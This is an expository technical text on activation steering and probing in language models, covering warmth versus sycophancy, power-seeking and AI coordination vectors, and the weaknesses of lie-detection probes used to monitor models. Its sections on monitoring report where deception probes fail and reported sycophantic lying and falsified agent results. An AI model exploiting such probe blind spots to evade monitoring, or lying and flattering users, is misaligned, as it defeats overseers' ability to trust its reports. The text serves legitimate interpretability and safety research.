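Random vectors of the same length show how much any disturbance of that size changes sentiment. The researcher should also check that the answers are still coherent, since a broken model can seem to have acquired a trait, as in the agency study.

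Showing that an effect is absent takes more answers than showing that one exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath call a difference negligible if Cohen's d is below 0.2. With n independent answers in each condition, the 95 per cent margin of error for a small d is about 1.96√(2/n), which is 0.88 for 10 answers, 0.39 for 50 and 0.28 for 100. Reducing the margin to 0.2 takes nearly 200 answers per condition, and more if several answers come from the same prompt.

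The researcher then repeats the test with a sentiment vector, because changing one concept can affect the other without the reverse being true, as happened for Ducky. The same set-up can show whether orthogonalisation helps. The researcher adjusts the strengths of the original and orthogonalised formality vectors until both raise formality equally, then compares how much each changes sentiment.

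## Steering sycophancy, honesty and other safety-relevant traits

A chatbot for people in distress should be warm without being sycophantic (telling users whatever they want to hear), but the two traits tend to rise and fall together. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in the emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. The post also cites Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to be warmer and found that they could become less accurate and more sycophantic.

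### Warmth and sycophancy

In October 2026, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues tried to separate such traits in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. The steering vectors keep their original angles, despite the word "Orthogonal" in the title. For the earlier beard and necktie directions, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the method writes the part of an activation in their plane as z₁u + z₂v, sets z₁ and z₂ to the levels the user wants, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The vectors are perpendicular only in the coordinates (z₁, z₂), which are the exact readings from earlier sections.

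For example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) contains two units of beard and one of necktie. Setting z₁ to zero leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is one unit of necktie. A simpler method sets the plain projection onto u to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8), where the beard value is −0.6. With the simpler method, setting one trait also changes the other, so the order in which traits are set matters.

The clearest results came from willingness to coordinate with other AI systems and desire for power, two traits whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards one trait at a fixed strength, varied the strength of the other, and measured how much the first trait's score changed. Compared with ordinary vector addition, the new method reduced the standard deviation of the power score from 2.17 to 1.11 and that of the coordination score from 1.24 to 0.68.

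Much of the improvement comes from setting levels instead of adding vectors. When the researchers steered the second trait down, the range over which they could move the first averaged 1.55 with addition and 3.22 with both the new method and setting plain projections. The new coordinates mainly removed the dependence on order. Results on Qwen3-8B were mixed. With the second trait steered up, the average range was smaller with the new method (0.38) than with addition (0.62).

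The method helped less for warmth and sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which Llama 2 preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, adding vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, adding in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting levels in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

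The best result is still much less warm than the unsteered model. The fifth row is also puzzling. Adding α to z₁ gives (z₁ + α)u + z₂v, which is the original activation plus αu, so by the published formulas the fourth and fifth rows should be the same. Elsewhere, Ogasawara and colleagues describe orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which would change the result.

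When the researchers plotted the activations of their training examples, the region for "warm and not sycophantic" was almost empty. They think some examples express both traits, although each was meant to show only one. But the warmth data included warm disagreement. For each of 1,000 prompts, language models wrote five answers with the same content, ranging from very cold to very warm. For 503 of the prompts, the answer had to contradict the user, and an AI reviewer found no answer at any level of warmth that endorsed the user's mistake.

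The gap may instead come from measuring the traits on separate datasets. The warmth data varied tone but kept agreement fixed, while the sycophancy data varied agreement without controlling tone. Neither dataset contained all four combinations of tone and agreement for the same question. The warmth direction may also partly represent answer length, since the warmest answer was longer than the coldest in 79.5 per cent of cases.

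### Why missing combinations are worse than correlation

If warm, honest answers are rare, one can still average the few that exist, and the estimate improves with more data. If there are none, more data of the same kind doesn't help. Write the average activation as

h = m + wa + sb + wsc,

where w is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cold one, s is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for an honest one, and c is whatever the model adds only when both traits are present. Comparing warm and cold answers among the sycophantic ones gives a + c. Only warm, honest answers can reveal a by itself.

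The linear representation hypothesis, in its simplest form, assumes that c is zero. If it isn't, the measured "warmth" vector includes a component specific to warm flattery, and adding the vector to an honest answer adds that component too. Making the vector orthogonal to the sycophancy vector b would not reliably remove c, because c can point in any direction. If the data contain only warm flattery and cold honesty, the problem is worse because the only available comparison gives a + b + c.

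The results on range independence suggest that the same gap in a model's own training data may also lead it to mix the two traits. But researchers can at least fill the gap in the data they use to measure directions by writing all four kinds of answer to the same message. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5.

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You're very close! It's 6." | "You're quite right! It's 5." |
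| Cold | "Wrong. The answer is just 6." | "Obviously. The answer is just 5." |

The answers should have similar lengths and styles in all four cells. Ogasawara and colleagues checked this in their own data with a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as word count and punctuation. It identified the correct warmth level out of five 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With a good dataset, the classifier's accuracy would be close to 20 per cent.

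### Whether sycophancy is one concept

A single sycophancy vector may combine several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true one (genuine agreement), and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, kept only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and varied the truth of the claim separately from the presence of praise.

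They computed difference-in-means vectors from nine datasets and compared the main direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, and then moved somewhat closer again. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both across all layers.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.07 does not require a separate direction for sycophantic agreement. Suppose a layer represents agreement along g and the truth of the user's claim along an orthogonal vector t, and that agreement and disagreement with true and false claims are all equally common. The average activation for sycophantic agreement is then g, and the average for the other three cases is (g + 2t)/3. The difference is ⅔(g − t). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives ⅔(g + t). The cosine between the two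 vectors is

(‖g‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖t‖²),

which is near 1 when the layer barely represents truth and 0 when g and t are equally long. The measured cosines could therefore mean that later layers represent whether the claim is true, and that sycophantic agreement is a combination of "agree" and "false".

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each vector. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, first for the steered behaviour and then for whichever of the other two changed most.

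| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6, 1.0 | 8.7, 0.4 | 9.3, 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4, 1.5 | 4.1, 0.2 | 3.9, 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1, 0.6 | 7.6, 2.2 | 38.8, 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise can change separately from agreement. It is weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, because a single vector for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. The researchers increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so there was almost no room to move either kind of agreement the other way.

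A test on harder questions avoids part of this problem. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with misinformation. Steering with the vector for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering with the vector for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a broad intervention against "sycophancy" could reduce agreement with users who are right.

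Sycophantic agreement may divide further, and not in the same way in every model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on a fact with giving up neutrality on an opinion. The steering vectors for these two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on new factual cases but 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma, the scores were 0.98 and 0.91.

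Separate vectors reduced factual sycophancy in Llama to 9 per cent and opinion sycophancy to 7 per cent, compared with 11 and 14 per cent for a combined vector. Some of this advantage may come from having two steering strengths to tune instead of one. The researchers did not make the vectors orthogonal.

These results are compatible with a shared source. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy mainly to a single weight matrix in ten of eleven open models, but one matrix can write several directions.

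### Role vectors nearly orthogonal to sycophancy

A vector can also reduce sycophancy without overlapping much with the usual sycophancy vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared other researchers' published vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" with a difference-in-means sycophancy vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The role vectors had been computed without any examples labelled for sycophancy, and the cosine between each of them and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

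Their test gives the model a user's philosophical opinion and two answers, one of which matches it. They measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer, in log-odds. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge reduced this preference 68 per cent as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen 3 32B.

The role vectors' projection onto the sycophancy vector cannot explain the Gemma result. At equal length, a role vector with a cosine of 0.17 would have at most 17 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect. The cosines for these three roles in Gemma were also zero or positive, so adding the role vectors should have left sycophancy unchanged or slightly increased it, rather than reduced it. Making the role vectors orthogonal to the sycophancy vector would change them very little, since the orthogonal component has more than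 98 per cent of their length. A developer who wanted a judge-like persona that did not affect sycophancy therefore could not rely on orthogonalisation.

The Qwen result is less certain. Random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, by 0.76 on average compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the three roles, and the effects of the random vectors varied widely. The Judge vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.9 for the sycophancy vector. A role's name also doesn't reliably predict whether adding its vector will reduce sycophancy. Adding the vectors for two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Kelkar and colleagues had to subtract them to reduce it in Qwen.

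A model that disagreed with everything would also score well on this test. To check for this, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it answered all 16 correctly, as it did without steering. This result is reassuring, but the sample is small. A model with an error rate of 17 per cent would still get all 16 right about one time in 20.

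### What overlap means for monitoring

Developers want to use probes to detect when a model is lying, but in a probe's training data, lies usually differ from honest answers in other ways too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists style, topic and word frequency among the features that correlate with truth in natural text. If a probe gives weight to such a cue, it raises false alarms on honest text that contains the cue and misses lies that lack it.

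von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for these errors in eight earlier probes. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, who deny established facts, and counted those denials as lies because the same models stated the truth as ordinary assistants. At first, each true answer followed the ordinary prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt.

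Another test made truth conflict with obedience. A model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
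|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. For its additional questions, they told the model always to give the wrong answer, inserted both a true and a false answer, and labelled each by its truth. This added the missing answers that were true but disobedient or false but obedient. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove obedience as a cue. The high score with characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters.

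The "Did you lie?" probe probably still responds to other cues. In Gemma 4 31B, it did almost perfectly when truth conflicted with obedience, with the likelihood of an answer, or with a character's beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for sycophancy. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to match the user's. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them. Chat training may widen the gap. In Llama 70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after.

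The ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to such failures. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) attributes failed transfer to truth directions for different tasks being nearly orthogonal. Ying and colleagues instead compared two probes by the correlation between their readings of the test activations. This correlation is a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations, as in the calculation for erasure. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

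The two measures can give nearly opposite results. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second, the probes' readings have a correlation of 0.995, because the probes differ only on the second coordinate, which hardly varies. Computing this correlation requires data from the new domain and a probe already trained on it, so developers cannot use it to anticipate problems with a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples.

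A probe with a good average score can still miss many cases or raise many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9 per cent of the cases. At 2 per cent it caught 56.8 per cent, but an agent that takes 100 neutral turns would then trigger about two false alarms. *Position* (2026) found that existing deception probes often reacted to harmless sarcasm and recitation.

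Several specialised probes may work better than one general direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 with the best probe for each type of deception. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper estimate unless developers know in advance which type to expect.

### What overlap means for steering

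A poor direction that would give wrong warnings in a monitor changes the model's behavior when it is used for steering. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a case in which steering for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. Side effects on safety are especially easy to miss when developers test only the trait they steered and the model's general abilities.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) audited a method that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The idea is that the model doesn't need to learn the trait from the training data if the vector already supplies it. They fine-tuned three open models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, increased the vector's strength from 0 to 3, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

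The hallucination vector sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. Compliance fell from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91 to 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination score fell much less and stayed at 70 per cent or above. The vector may mostly have prevented damage from the fine-tuning, since training on hallucinated answers without it left the models far more compliant with harmful requests than training on sycophantic answers did.

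The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Compliance on HarmBench fell from 20 to 14 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, didn't change in Qwen2.5-14B, and rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent in Llama. On XSTest, another collection of unsafe prompts, Llama became slightly safer, while compliance in Qwen2.5-14B rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased, so that test would not have revealed these changes in compliance.

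Each result comes from a single training run without confidence intervals. The 3.7-point rise in Llama could be chance variation between runs, but the hallucination results are large and in the same direction in all three models. Tang and colleagues suggest that the persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal, but they did not measure the angles between them. Even if they had, the behavioural couplings in the previous section show that neither small nor large angles would have established whether the traits are entangled.

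A direction that detects truth well may still be poor for steering a model toward it. Ying and colleagues isolated one general direction that detected truth across all their datasets and others that each worked on only one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the dataset-specific directions raised the log-odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favors directions computed from facts.

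In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They found no relation between how well a vector steered and how far apart its positive and negative examples were. Across all their trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for answers from models that were only prompted. Developers therefore need to check whether a steered model still answers the question, as well as whether it has become less sycophantic.

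### What overlap means for erasure

Erasure can remove an ability along with an unwanted trait. Suppose again that a model represents agreement along g and the truth of the user's claim along t, and that these vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. The vector for sycophantic agreement then points along g − t. Projecting it out turns both g and t into (g + t)/2, so the model can no longer distinguish agreeing with a false claim from disagreeing with a true one.

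| Case | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a true claim | g + t | g + t |
| Agrees with a false claim | g | (g + t)/2 |
| Disagrees with a true claim | t | (g + t)/2 |
| Disagrees with a false claim | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe can now predict only half of the variance in whether the claim is true. But genuine agreement is still easy to detect, because it has the highest reading along g + t. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their vector for genuine agreement still detected it after they removed the directions for sycophantic agreement from Qwen3-30B's later layers. The removal could still have erased some information about truth, which they would have had to test separately.

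Ying and colleagues tested what else was lost when they erased one kind of truth with LEACE. New probes for each of the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to domains where such probes had worked before the erasure. Testing each remaining kind only on its own data would have missed this damage.
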